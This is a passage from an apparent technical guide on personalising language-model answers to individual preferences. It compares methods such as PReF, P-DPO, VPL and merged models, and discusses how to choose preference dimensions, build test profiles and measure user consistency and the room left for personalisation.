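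Interactions between preferences need a similar addition. For the earlier example user, who likes short answers unless the content is technical, a base reward for answers that are both long and technical could add the missing 8 points.

Two base rewards, L and L², are enough to express Ben's preference for about one page, where L is the length in pages. Weights of 2 on L and −1 on L² give a reward of 2L − L², which is 0.75 for half a page, 1 for one page and 0 for two. Changing the weight on L changes which length gets the highest reward, so the same base rewards can serve users who want different lengths.

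Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PAL, which handles middle levels more directly. It represents each user as an ideal point and scores each answer by its distance from that point. PAL reached only 61% after 20 comparisons, the lowest of the three methods. But every simulated user wanted one end of a dimension or the other, so the test did not measure how well a method represents preferences in between.

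### From a reward to an answer

PReF and LoRe score answers, so a separate method has to generate them. One option is best-of-N sampling with the user's own reward instead of the pooled one. This can only return an answer that the language model generates, so a user with an unusual combination of preferences may need a large N.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, found that the candidate answers often already included suitable ones, but general reward models failed to pick them out. They trained a small network to choose, using the language model's internal representations of the prompt, the user's history and each candidate. The network needs no labelled comparisons from the user, and they report that it matches methods that do. Its training target was word overlap with text the user had written. That suits tasks such as writing in someone's voice, but Ben's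 writing might be a poor guide to how he wants a heat pump explained.

### Learned user embeddings

Personalised direct preference optimisation (P-DPO) trains the language model itself to tailor its responses to each user. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give each user an *embedding*, a short series of vectors that the model reads before the prompt as if they were words. Training adjusts the embeddings and the language model together.

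Let y₁ be the answer that user u chose and y₂ the one they rejected. The model's preference for y₁ when it reads user u's embedding is

Δ(u) = β ln[π(y₁ | x, u) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β ln[π(y₂ | x, u) / π_ref(y₂ | x)].

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model and β controls how far the two may drift apart. Training minimises the average of

−α ln σ(Δ(u)) − (1 − α) ln σ(Δ(0)),

where 0 stands for a generic user. The first term fits the individual. The second fits the same choice again with the generic embedding, so that embedding learns from everybody's choices. If α is 0.5, Δ(u) is 1.0 and Δ(0) is 0.2, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.60, or about 0.46.

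P-DPO gives an unknown user the generic embedding, so the answers are much the same as ordinary pooled training would give. If the user supplies a written description, the model also takes that as input. To learn the user's unstated preferences, P-DPO would need further training on their choices, whereas PReF and LoRe need only a few new weights.

Li and colleagues propose two designs for the embeddings. One adds an individual offset to the generic embedding, and the other mixes a small set of shared vectors using weights specific to each user. The second resembles reward factorisation, but it does not assume that the effects of preferences add up, because the language model's response to a mixture of vectors can differ from the sum of their separate effects. P-DPO could therefore learn an exception or an interaction from enough examples, but it is not guaranteed to handle a combination of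 preferences that was rare in training.

In one test, Li and colleagues replaced the real choices of ten people who had compared summaries, so that three always chose the shorter summary and seven always chose the longer one. For the three, the trained model produced empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as correct, since an empty summary is the best possible answer for a user who always prefers the shorter one. A real person who likes short summaries still wants a summary, but nothing in the training choices showed when a summary was too short.

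The test of P-DPO on P-SOUPS data covered three dimensions but treated the six preferences as six separate users, so no user wanted answers that were, for example, both concise and friendly. On average, P-DPO won about 91% of comparisons with ordinary direct preference optimisation. It also won 70% of comparisons with the starting model when that model's prompt stated the right preference. These results show that P-DPO can learn one preference without being told what it is, but the test did not examine whether it can combine two.

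On PRISM, P-DPO beat ordinary direct preference optimisation in 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons, with GPT-4o as judge. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good models could each have scored above 50%. When Kirk and colleagues later had PRISM participants judge the answers, P-DPO was only marginally better than pooled training.

### Latent user variables

Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL) infers a hidden, or *latent*, variable z for each user. A network called an *encoder* takes a few of the user's comparisons and returns a probability distribution over z. The reward model then scores answers as r(x, y, z). The system can adapt to a new user from their answers to a few questions, without further training.

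Training maximises

E[ln P(the user's choices | z)] − κ KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for this user, N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution that is the same for everyone, and KL measures the difference between them. The constant κ sets how heavily this difference is penalised. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising chance patterns in a few comparisons, but it also penalises all the information z carries about the user.

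Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users who judged answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. They kept only pairs of answers on which the users disagreed, and inferred z from two to eight comparisons drawn from a small fixed set. With GPT-2, VPL correctly predicted 75% of choices when there were two types of user and 61% when there were four, compared with 50% and 53% for the pooled model.

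**Collapse into one reward.** Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can stop using z. They suggest this happens because choices about complex texts are noisy and hard to compress, which makes z unreliable early in training, and because the reward model sees the whole prompt and answer and can predict many choices without z. Once the reward model ignores z, the encoder can avoid the KL penalty by returning the same distribution for everyone. VPL then scores answers the same way for every user, as a pooled model does, even though it still takes information about the user as input.

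To detect this, Kim and Kim measured what share of z's components varied across users. With four types of user, the share was 0% in all six settings. VPL predicted about 57% of choices correctly, the same as the pooled model.

With two types, VPL avoided a full collapse in four of six settings, but still did no better than the pooled model. In one of these settings, 88% of the components varied, yet accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for the pooled model. Showing personalisation therefore requires measuring the gain over a pooled model, even when the latent variable differs between users. The pooled model's accuracy of 62%, compared with 50% in Poddar and colleagues' experiment, suggests that Kim and Kim's data included many pairs on which both types agreed. Knowing the user is less useful on such data, which may partly explain why VPL stopped using z.

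Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) tries to prevent VPL's collapse, using the idea that two people with exactly opposite tastes should have opposite values of z. For each user, Kim and Kim create a fictitious one by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair. When VPL worked properly on a simple dataset, the two users' distributions of z had means of opposite sign and nearly the same variance. When it collapsed, both users had the same distribution.

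SPL turns this pattern into a training signal and makes two changes to the model:

- An extra penalty is smallest when the two means point in opposite directions and the variances match. An encoder that ignores the choices cannot meet both conditions.
- A series of transformations lets z take more complex shapes than a normal distribution. Information that reverses under the swap shifts z, while information that stays the same only rescales it.
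- The reward model adjusts how much it relies on z, giving it more influence when the user's choices send a clear signal.

With four types of user, SPL predicted about 62% of choices, nearly 5 points more than the pooled model, and its training took less than 2% longer than VPL's. With two types, the gain was only about 1 point. The swap prevents the encoder from ignoring a user's choices, but does not teach the model how preferences combine. Each user in these datasets judged by a single quality, so the results don't show how well SPL would work for someone who wants both honesty and brevity.

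### Merging models trained on single preferences

Jang and colleagues' 2023 method, also called P-SOUPS, was an early attempt at combinations that the system had not seen in training. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Tulu-7B for each of the six preferences in their dataset, with GPT-4 supplying the training choices. For a user who wanted a simple, concise and friendly answer, they took the three matching models and averaged their parameters:

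θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1.

Training a separate model for each preference was attractive because it limited the extra training needed as dimensions were added. With two opposing preferences on each of n dimensions, there are 2n preferences but 2ⁿ combinations. Three dimensions need six models to cover eight combinations, and ten dimensions would need 20 models to cover 1,024. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, the number of combinations doubled to 16, but they had to train only two more models. Their main alternative, a single model trained with the preferences in its prompt, had to be trained again on all 16 combinations.

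The method assumes that averaging models' parameters also combines their behaviour. If training for preference i changes the starting parameters θ₀ by δᵢ, averaging three models with equal weights gives θ₀ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃)/3, so the merged model receives only a third of each change. It may express each preference less strongly than the model trained for that preference alone, and changes to the same parameters may interfere. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the merged model with each single-preference model on the preference that model was trained for. Steering vectors, which add a learned direction to a model's internal activations, rely on a similar assumption.

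Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred the merged models to the jointly trained one in 53% of comparisons, while human judges preferred the jointly trained one in 56%. Merging was therefore competitive with joint training but probably no better, and it took much less compute. Jang and colleagues kept the version of each trained model with the highest reward on the 50 test prompts, which gave trained models an advantage over plain prompting.

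Their scoring rule makes it hard to tell whether the merged models met all three preferences. A model gained a point for each dimension on which it beat its rival, lost a point for each defeat, and won overall if its total was positive. It could lose on conciseness and still win overall through simplicity and friendliness, even though the user had asked for all three. The experiment also treated each preference as either on or off, so it did not test whether intermediate weights, such as equal parts of the concise and informative models, would give Ben his single page.

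| Method | Data needed per user | Assumption about combination | Failure to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | A description or some past choices | The language model works out the trade-offs | It drops a preference or ignores the weights |
| Reward factorisation (PReF, LoRe) | Roughly 5 to 50 comparisons | Base rewards add up, with fixed weights for each user | It misses exceptions, interactions and middle levels that no base reward captures |
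| Learned embeddings (P-DPO) | Enough comparisons to include the user in training | No fixed rule; the language model learns one from its training users | New users get generic answers, and rare combinations are unpredictable |
| Latent variables (VPL, SPL) | 2 to 8 comparisons in VPL's original test | No fixed rule; the reward model learns how to use z | The model ignores z and gives everyone the same reward (mainly VPL) |
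| Merged models (P-SOUPS) | A list of wanted preferences | Averaging parameters combines behaviour | Preferences weaken or interfere with one another |

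## Choosing the dimensions and how finely to divide them

An evaluator first decides which preference dimensions to test and how many levels to give each one. A test without a warmth dimension cannot show whether Chloe gets the encouragement she wants, and a test that divides length only into "short" and "long" has no level that matches Ben's preference. The dimensions can come from theory, from labels other researchers have already attached to answers, or from what users choose and say.

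### Dimensions from theory: AlignX

Linguists study register, the way people adjust their language to a situation, which suggests dimensions such as formality. Psychologists have lists of traits and needs. AlignX, a dataset of 1.3 million preference examples, draws heavily on psychology. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, assembled its 90 dimensions from three kinds of source:

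- Forty are psychological or demographic. They include age, gender, the Big Five personality traits, 16 dimensions based on Maslow's hierarchy of needs and 17 from Henry Murray's list of needs, such as order and autonomy.
- Seven come from research on aligning language models, such as honesty and complexity.
- Forty-three are interest tags from content platforms, from law to weddings.

A user's direction on each dimension is positive, negative or neutral, which allows 3⁹⁰, or about 10⁴³, profiles.

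Most of the "users" are constructed from Reddit replies. For each post, a language model rated every reply on all 90 dimensions. Li and colleagues then grouped the replies by their ratings, drew two from different groups and designated one as preferred. The user's direction on a dimension is positive if the preferred reply showed more of that trait than the other reply, negative if it showed less, and neutral if the two were equal. To build a matching persona, Li and colleagues searched for other replies and comparisons with similar ratings, and had a language model describe someone who would make that choice. Because each persona combines similar material from different places, it may not resemble any one person.

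One of the two methods works in reverse, inferring a 90-dimension profile from a persona. A language model labels the preference directions in each part of the persona, and the system averages the labels and adds the result to the prompt as a phrase such as "Low Agreeableness, Concise communication style". Inferring the profile was harder than using it. The positive preferences the method inferred were right only 36% of the time and the negative ones 42%, but supplying the correct directions raised accuracy on AlignX's own test from 71% to 91%.

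The accuracy of the labels is hard to judge. The language model agreed with the consensus of four human annotators on 85% of directions, close to the 90% agreement among the humans. But the precision and recall figures for inferred preferences imply that about four in five of the correct directions were neutral. If the same was true of the directions the annotators checked, always answering "neutral" would have matched the consensus about 80% of the time.

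AlignX is a useful checklist of what might matter to people, but many of its dimensions are poorly suited to testing answers. Knowing that someone likes camping doesn't help much in choosing how to explain a heat pump to them. AlignX also can't record Ben's preference for medium-length answers, because "neutral" means that he has no clear preference.

### Dimensions from existing labels: MRMBench

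Evaluators can reuse existing labels instead of collecting new ones. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing Preference Representations* to build MRMBench, a benchmark for reward models. They took ratings of harmlessness from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from the HelpSteer dataset. The easy version merges the original four or five levels into two, and the hard version merges them into three.

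MRMBench tests what a reward model's final internal state contains, before the last layer turns it into a score. Huo and colleagues train a simple linear classifier, called a *probe*, to predict an answer's label from that state, without changing the reward model. If the probe predicts verbosity well, the internal state contains information about verbosity, but the reward may not depend on it.

No reward model ranked high on all six dimensions. RM-Gemma-2B, for example, scored 90.9% on complexity in the easy version but only 54.5% on harmlessness, barely better than chance. Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data may not cover some dimensions well enough, or that the dimensions may be hard to balance during training.

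However, the individual scores need careful interpretation. Five of the 16 models in the main results scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. About 87% of the training answers for that task have the label "basic", so these probes may have predicted "basic" every time. Evaluators should always report the score from always guessing the most common level. Another model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 67% on harmlessness with two levels and 79% with three. Merging labels turns a three-level prediction into a two-level one, so a well-trained probe should score at least as high with two levels. Some low scores may therefore come from poorly trained probes.

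### Taste or quality?

A personalisation test needs dimensions on which reasonable people want different things. Of MRMBench's six dimensions, complexity and verbosity clearly qualify, but correctness and coherence do not, because Asha, Ben and Chloe all want a true explanation that they can follow.

Everyone wants a helpful answer too, but what helps depends on the person. A helpfulness rating already reflects whether the answer's length and depth suited the reader, so treating helpfulness as a separate preference would count length and depth twice. Harmlessness is partly a matter of quality and partly of values. Almost everyone agrees that pipe bomb instructions are harmful, but people disagree about offensive jokes. Huo and colleagues note that standards of harm vary with culture and religion.

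The test should still include the quality dimensions as controls. The evaluator measures them in every answer but never assigns a user a preference for lower quality. Without these measurements, a model could satisfy Asha's wish for brevity by leaving out something essential, and the evaluator might not detect it.

Every level of a taste dimension should describe something that a user could reasonably want, but careless wording can turn a matter of taste into one of quality. The hard version of MRMBench describes the most verbose answers as containing "excessive details that are somewhat redundant". That description doesn't fit what Chloe wants, which is a long answer without redundancy.

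### Dimensions from users

Users' choices and writing can reveal dimensions that nobody thought to list. *Promptile* (2026), a system for reusing people's prompting strategies, categorises the preferences that users express in their prompts. One category, which none of MRMBench's six dimensions covers, is how the model should proceed through a conversation, as opposed to what its answers contain.

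In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extract interpretable features from recorded choices without specifying the features in advance. They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both answers in every pair are equally warm, analysing the choices cannot show that users care about warmth. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets. Raters favour these concepts overall, so a list based on them, like one based on the eigenvalue elbow, could miss what matters to a minority.

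A language model can also propose the dimensions. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a model wrote reasons for choosing each of two options, then condensed the reasons into named dimensions with a description of each end. It produced 15 dimensions for language-model answers, including conciseness, structure, clarity and emotional resonance. These overlapped far more than the dimensions it found for films, wines or moral dilemmas. On a scale from 0 (redundant) to 1 (unrelated to the others), they averaged 0.54, compared with at least 0.83 in the other three domains.

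The 15 dimensions also captured only 6% of the variation between answers, though that variation includes differences in subject matter that users may not care about. A better test is whether the dimensions predict people's choices, which Wojtowicz and colleagues checked only for dilemmas and films. A model restricted to the discovered dimensions predicted choices better than one restricted to the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

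People's approval of a dimension is weaker evidence. In one version of the film experiment, participants could remove any inferred preference they disagreed with. They liked the resulting profiles better, but those profiles did not predict their choices more accurately.

### When people use different dimensions

All of these approaches produce one list for everybody. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, give reason to doubt that one list can suit everyone. They showed 20 people the same 600 pairs of app screens generated by language models and asked which screen in each pair was better. On average, any two participants agreed 62% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

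Thirteen of the participants then explained their choices on the 106 most evenly divided pairs. They repeatedly mentioned four considerations: imagery, readability against visual polish, simplicity against completeness, and light against dark colours. Some participants mentioned only some of these. Others cared about the same one but wanted opposite things, such as more pictures or fewer. Two participants both favoured imagery and polish, but one wanted simple screens and the other complete ones.

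What participants cared about also depended on the screen. For example, they were more likely to mention readable fonts when judging a reading app. In a follow-up with 12 new people, some who had said they preferred minimal designs chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier. Peng and colleagues conclude that people often don't know which preferences matter until they see a particular case.

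The follow-up also compared two ways of picking a screen from the same set of candidates. A selector that used eight of the person's choices won 60% of its comparisons overall, while one that used the person's written description won 51%. The first selector also used thousands of judgements from the original participants, so this result does not show that eight choices reveal more than a description. In an offline test, the first selector predicted 61.1% of a new person's choices before seeing any of them and 62.1% after seeing eight.

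Peng and colleagues studied app screens rather than text, and collected reasons only for pairs that people disagreed on, but an evaluator with a fixed list of dimensions can still guard against the same problems. Users should be able to give a dimension no weight. They should also choose between real answers to several kinds of prompt, in addition to filling in a questionnaire. Asking users to explain some of their choices shows what the list leaves out, and if a fifth of the reasons fit none of the dimensions, the list is too short.

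A more flexible alternative attaches each preference to the situation that triggers it. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example profile with 43 such preferences, including one to put the answer before the explanation when the assistant gives a conclusion. This format can express exceptions, but the evaluator needs prompts that trigger every condition.

### Writing and checking the levels

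Each level needs a definition and at least one *anchor*, an example answer that shows raters what the level means. For technical depth, an evaluator might write:

| Level | Definition | Anchor for "How does a heat pump work?" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No technical terms | It takes heat from the air outside and moves it into your home, like a fridge in reverse. |
| Medium | Technical terms, each explained | A fluid called the refrigerant absorbs heat outdoors, then a pump (the compressor) makes it hot enough to warm your home. |
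| High | Technical terms without explanation | The refrigerant evaporates at low pressure outdoors, and compression raises its condensing temperature above that of the heating circuit. |

The anchors are all about 20 words long, so raters will not learn to treat length as a sign of depth. A full set would include anchors for other topics.

Anyone reusing a dataset's labels has to keep their original definitions. In HelpSteer, the middle level of complexity means someone with a high-school education can probably follow the answer. MRMBench's hard version uses the same ratings for its middle level but describes it as requiring at least a bachelor's degree. A user who picked a level from one description could get answers that match the other.

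The levels of a dimension need not form a scale. *LikeBench* (2025) describes several ways a user might want a model to ask clarifying questions: hardly ever, one after a best-guess answer, or two or three in a batch. The third option differs from the second in the order of question and answer as well as in the number of questions.

For levels that form a scale, the evaluator should check that people can tell neighbouring ones apart. If the scale is how technical an answer is, raters see two answers to the same prompt, one at each level, and say which is more technical. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a common threshold in perception experiments is 75%. If raters are right in 85 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 91%, which is entirely above the threshold, so the levels pass. If they are right in only 60, the evaluator should rewrite the levels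 or merge them.

Asking people which of two options is better is safer here than asking how much better it is. When Peng and colleagues let participants call one screen "much better" than another, one participant did so in 0.2% of judgements and another in 94%.

A level is worth including in the test only if some users prefer it to the levels next to it. It is not enough that raters can tell the levels apart, since they may easily distinguish a 300-word answer from a 400-word one while users are equally happy with both.

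### Two kinds of correlation

Dimensions can be correlated across answers, across users, or both. The evaluator measures the first by scoring a large set of answers on every dimension and correlating the scores, and the second by correlating the levels of each dimension that different users want.

Suppose length and technical depth correlate at 0.7 across answers, but users' preferences for them correlate at only 0.1. Long answers are usually technical, but people who want long answers are hardly more likely than others to want technical ones. The evaluator should keep both dimensions and add separating pairs, as in Dan's case. If the figures were reversed, ordinary answers would separate the dimensions well, but a model could guess a user's wish for depth from their wish for length. If both correlations are close to 1, the evaluator can probably merge the two dimensions.

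Li and colleagues conclude that the dimensions in AlignX are largely independent, because 99.65% of pairs have correlations below 0.5. But the directions they correlated come from differences between two replies, so the figure describes the replies and is weak evidence of which tastes go together in people. Neutral directions also lower the correlations. For example, if two dimensions are each non-neutral in a random 10% of examples and always point the same way when both are non-neutral, their correlation is only 0.1.

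The correlation among users is harder to measure. With 100 users, a true correlation of zero can easily come out as 0.1 or −0.1 by chance. Noisy measurements of each person's preferences also make the measured correlation weaker. If half the variation in the measured levels is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3.

### Cutting 81 profiles to nine

Adding a fourth dimension, structure, to the heat-pump example gives 3⁴ = 81 profiles. With 50 prompts per profile, testing them all would take 4,050 answers. The following nine profiles need only 450:

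| Profile | Length | Depth | Warmth | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | terse | low | brisk | prose |
| 2 | terse | medium | warm | lists |
| 3 (Asha) | terse | high | neutral | mixed |
| 4 (Ben) | moderate | low | warm | mixed |
| 5 | moderate | medium | neutral | prose |
| 6 | moderate | high | brisk | lists |
| 7 | verbose | low | neutral | lists |
| 8 | verbose | medium | brisk | mixed |
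| 9 (Chloe) | verbose | high | warm | prose |

Statisticians call this an *orthogonal array*. Every level appears in three profiles, and each pair of levels from any two dimensions appears together exactly once. To build the array, the evaluator numbers the levels of length and depth 0, 1 and 2, and lists their nine combinations. Dividing length + depth by 3 leaves a remainder that sets the warmth, and dividing length + 2 × depth by 3 leaves one that sets the structure. The evaluator can choose which remainder stands for which level. Here, matching 0, 1 and 2 to brisk, warm and neutral includes Asha, Ben and Chloe in the set.

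Every level gets 150 answers, compared with 50 for most levels in a one-at-a-time test of the same size. The average for "warm" comes from profiles 2, 4 and 9, which together include every length, depth and structure. If the effects of the dimensions simply add up, those of length, depth and structure cancel out, and the evaluator can estimate the effect of warmth separately.

The calculation goes wrong when dimensions interact. Suppose a model satisfies 50% of users who want long technical answers and 80% of all other users, regardless of the warmth or structure they prefer. Only profile 9 combines "verbose" with "high", so it scores 50% and the other eight score 80%. Profile 9 is also "warm" and "prose", so each of those settings averages (80 + 80 + 50) / 3 = 70%, while the other warmth and structure settings average 80%. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model has trouble with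 warmth and with prose.

The same problem affects all six pairs of dimensions. The set cannot separate the interaction between any two dimensions from the main effects of the other two. For example, it cannot separate the interaction between length and depth from the main effects of warmth and structure. Nine average scores are just enough to estimate one overall average and two effects for each of the four dimensions, so no scores are left to reveal when an interaction has been mistaken for a main effect.

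Testing one more profile can expose it. If the effects simply added together, the nine scores would predict 70% for a user who wants a verbose, high-depth, brisk answer in lists. The model scores 50%, so something other than warmth and prose must be responsible. An evaluator who suspects an interaction should add such profiles from the start. Alternatively, a well-chosen set of 27 profiles can separate all four main effects from every two-way interaction, although some interactions remain mixed with one another.

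A balanced set gives rare and common profiles equal weight, so its average score does not estimate how satisfied real users would be. To estimate that, the evaluator needs to find out how often people want each profile, then sample profiles in those proportions or weight the results to match.

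## Collecting preferences and building test pairs

Once the dimensions and levels are fixed, an evaluator needs users with known preferences and pairs of answers that reveal them. The users can be real people, mixtures of reward models, or characters that a language model plays. Real people's preferences are what ultimately matter, but each person supplies few choices, and some contradict one another. Artificial users can supply as many consistent choices as the evaluator wants, but real people might not make the same ones.

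### Real people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom then chatted with language models. These participants rated 68,371 answers from 21 models, which is about 49 answers per person but only about six conversations per person.

Participants chose the topics of six conversations, two on anything they liked, two about their values and two on something controversial. In each, they rated up to four answers to their opening prompt, each from a different model, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn. More than half of the ratings come from these later turns, where the answers were more alike. Four opening answers make six pairs, so six conversations produce about 36 opening pairs per person, but these cover only six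 prompts.

PRISM can test whether a method predicts real people's choices, especially where values are involved, and whether a questionnaire is a good substitute for those choices. In the survey, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little disagreement. Value alignment averaged only 54, and its ratings varied much more. After each conversation, participants rated how much the same attributes had mattered in their choice of model, and these ratings correlated only weakly with their survey answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the task design may have weakened the correlation. Even so, an evaluator should not assume that a questionnaire profile will predict choices.

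PRISM cannot test length preferences properly, because Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their answers to 50 words. That might suit Asha, but Chloe would never see the long explanation she wants. Direct disagreement is also hard to measure because participants wrote their own prompts. Each participant took part only once, for about 70 minutes, so the data do not show how preferences change. To test a system that tracks changing preferences, *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) had to create the changes by reversing some PRISM users' preferences.

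The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons covering five countries and several languages. At least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so an evaluator can measure how often people disagree about them.

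### Mixtures of reward models

In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) created the artificial users on whom LoRe did best. Each user's score for an answer is a weighted average of ten reward models' scores, with random weights.

Eight strong language models answered each of 10,402 prompts, so the evaluator knows how any such user would rank eight good answers to each prompt. This makes PersonalLLM suitable for studies that need many users. For example, Zollo and colleagues simulated 10,000 earlier users and tested whether their choices could help a system adapt to a new user. Examples from similar users helped slightly more than the new user's own examples on unrelated topics.

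PersonalLLM is less suitable for testing several fine-grained preferences. Its reward models do not correspond to named dimensions, so an evaluator cannot request a user who wants terse, technical answers. Most users also depend heavily on one reward model. A parameter α controls how evenly a user's weights are spread across the ten reward models, and Zollo and colleagues set it to 0.05 in their personalisation experiments. The squares of a user's weights then add up to (1 + α)/(1 + 10α) = 0.7 on average. The largest weight is never smaller than that sum, so it also averages at least 0.7. A method could therefore do well by working out which reward model a user most resembles.

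Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users behave like people, but they did check how closely the population's answers to opinion survey questions matched those of the US public. The population scored 0.839, where 1 is a perfect match, which was higher than the score of any language model in an earlier study. But the score compares the spread of answers one question at a time, so a population could match the public on every question even if no user had a realistic combination of opinions.

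### Described personas

A persona is easier to interpret because the evaluator knows the intended profile exactly. For example, an evaluator can tell a language model to choose as a heating engineer who wants terse, technical answers. Personas can therefore cover rare combinations, exceptions and middle levels such as Ben's single page. However, they cannot show whether real heating engineers choose that way, because the choices reflect how the language model interprets the description.

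Zollo and colleagues found that personas disagreed with one another much less than the mixed users did. For close to 90% of prompts, a majority of the 1,000 personas preferred the same one of the eight answers, while a majority of the mixed users agreed on an answer for about half. However, the study used a reward model to play the personas, and a language model trained to follow instructions might have produced more varied preferences. More disagreement is also not necessarily more realistic.

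Some tests in *Using Context Is Not Enough* still use the single-quality users from Poddar and colleagues' experiment. These users appear in both training and testing, so the tests measure only whether a method can recognise a familiar rule on new prompts.

### Room for personalisation

Before comparing methods, an evaluator should check how much any method could gain on the data. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, a study from the University of Cambridge and the AI company Cohere, propose four diagnostics:

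- Disagreement between users is the share of pairs that are *contested*, meaning that at least one user chooses differently from the others. A stricter version counts only pairs on which at least 30% of users depart from the majority.
- Consistency is how stable each user's own choices are.
- A minority user is someone whose choices a majority vote of all the users predicts less than half the time.
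- *Room for personalisation* is the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and the limit that users' own consistency sets.

Suppose a pooled model correctly predicts 65% of choices, and users follow their own preferences 85% of the time, with the rest of their choices unpredictable. Even a perfect personalised model would score only 85%, so personalisation can add at most 20 percentage points. A model that scores 75% achieves half of that. Expressing a gain as a share of the maximum possible gain makes it easier to compare populations that disagree to different extents.

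Dong and colleagues applied the diagnostics to the P-SOUPS, TL;DR and PersonalLLM datasets. P-SOUPS has opposing preferences that were set in advance. TL;DR contains people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and Dong and colleagues used those from the five most active annotators. For PersonalLLM, they used eight of the reward models as users, without mixing them.

| Dataset | Users | Contested pairs | At least 30% dissent | Majority vote's accuracy for each user | Consistency |
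|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | perfect, by construction |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | perfect, by construction |
| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | unknown |

The share of contested pairs rises with the number of users, because a single dissenter makes a pair contested. If each user independently rejected the usual choice 10% of the time, five users would disagree on 41% of pairs and eight users on 57%. This effect may explain some of the difference between TL;DR and PersonalLLM. By the stricter measure, users disagree more in TL;DR than in PersonalLLM.

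### Measuring consistency

To measure how consistent users' preferences are, an evaluator has to show them some pairs twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

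A model could score higher than the 68% agreement between first and repeated choices, because either choice can depart from the user's preference. If users follow their preference 80% of the time, two choices agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a model that knew the preference would score 80%. But 68% agreement could also arise if 36% of choices were completely firm and the rest were coin tosses, and then no model could beat 68%. The true limit lies between 68% and 80%, before allowing for sampling error, which is at least 10 points either way with so few repeats.

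In the worked example, users who follow their preferences 85% of the time would agree with themselves on only 74.5% of repeats. An evaluator who mistook 74.5% for the ceiling would think there were fewer than 10 points left to gain instead of 20.

Because of this inconsistency, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on strong preferences. This gives cleaner results, but many fine-grained preferences are slight, and the test doesn't measure how well a model handles those.

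### Eight methods on three datasets

For most of their eight methods, Dong and colleagues trained the same language model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly with the largest amount of training data.

| Method | Use of information about the user | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | None, and no further training | 62 | 65 | 51 |
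| Pooled model | None | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| Retrieval | Three relevant past pairs in a language model's prompt | 51 | 49 | 48 |
| Conditional model | User's identifier in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 50 |
| Individual models | Separate model for each user | 86 | 62 | 80 |
| VPL | Latent variable inferred from the user's choices | 74 | 64 | 62 |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO) | Small network trained to predict choices from a user's examples | 81 | 59 | 51 |
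| Personalised reward model | Learned embedding, with P-DPO's two-part objective | 88 | 68 | 86 |

The personalised reward model's gains depended on how much improvement was possible. On P-SOUPS, the pooled model scored 49% and the artificial users were perfectly consistent, so the largest possible gain was 51 points. The personalised model gained 37. On PersonalLLM, it gained 14 of a possible 26. On TL;DR, it gained only 4 points over the pooled model and 3 over the existing reward model, which had no training on these users. Without repeated choices from the annotators, nobody can tell how much of the possible gain those 4 points represent.

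Dong and colleagues report that methods differ by up to 36 points, the gap between the personalised reward model and the conditional model on P-SOUPS. An evaluator who used only TL;DR would have found every method except retrieval within 9 points of the best.

The ranking also depended on the amount of data, because sharing information between users helped only once the model had enough data to tell them apart. With 1,000 training pairs from P-SOUPS, the personalised reward model scored 55%, compared with 74% for individual models. With 10,000 pairs, it scored 83%, compared with 79% for individual models.

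Majority voting predicted only 33% of one PersonalLLM user's choices. For that user, the pooled model scored 35%, the personalised reward model 57% and a separately trained individual model 71%. The personalised reward model had the best average, but it scored 14 points below the individual model for this user. A loss that size for one user in eight lowers the average by less than 2 points, so evaluators need to report results for each user.

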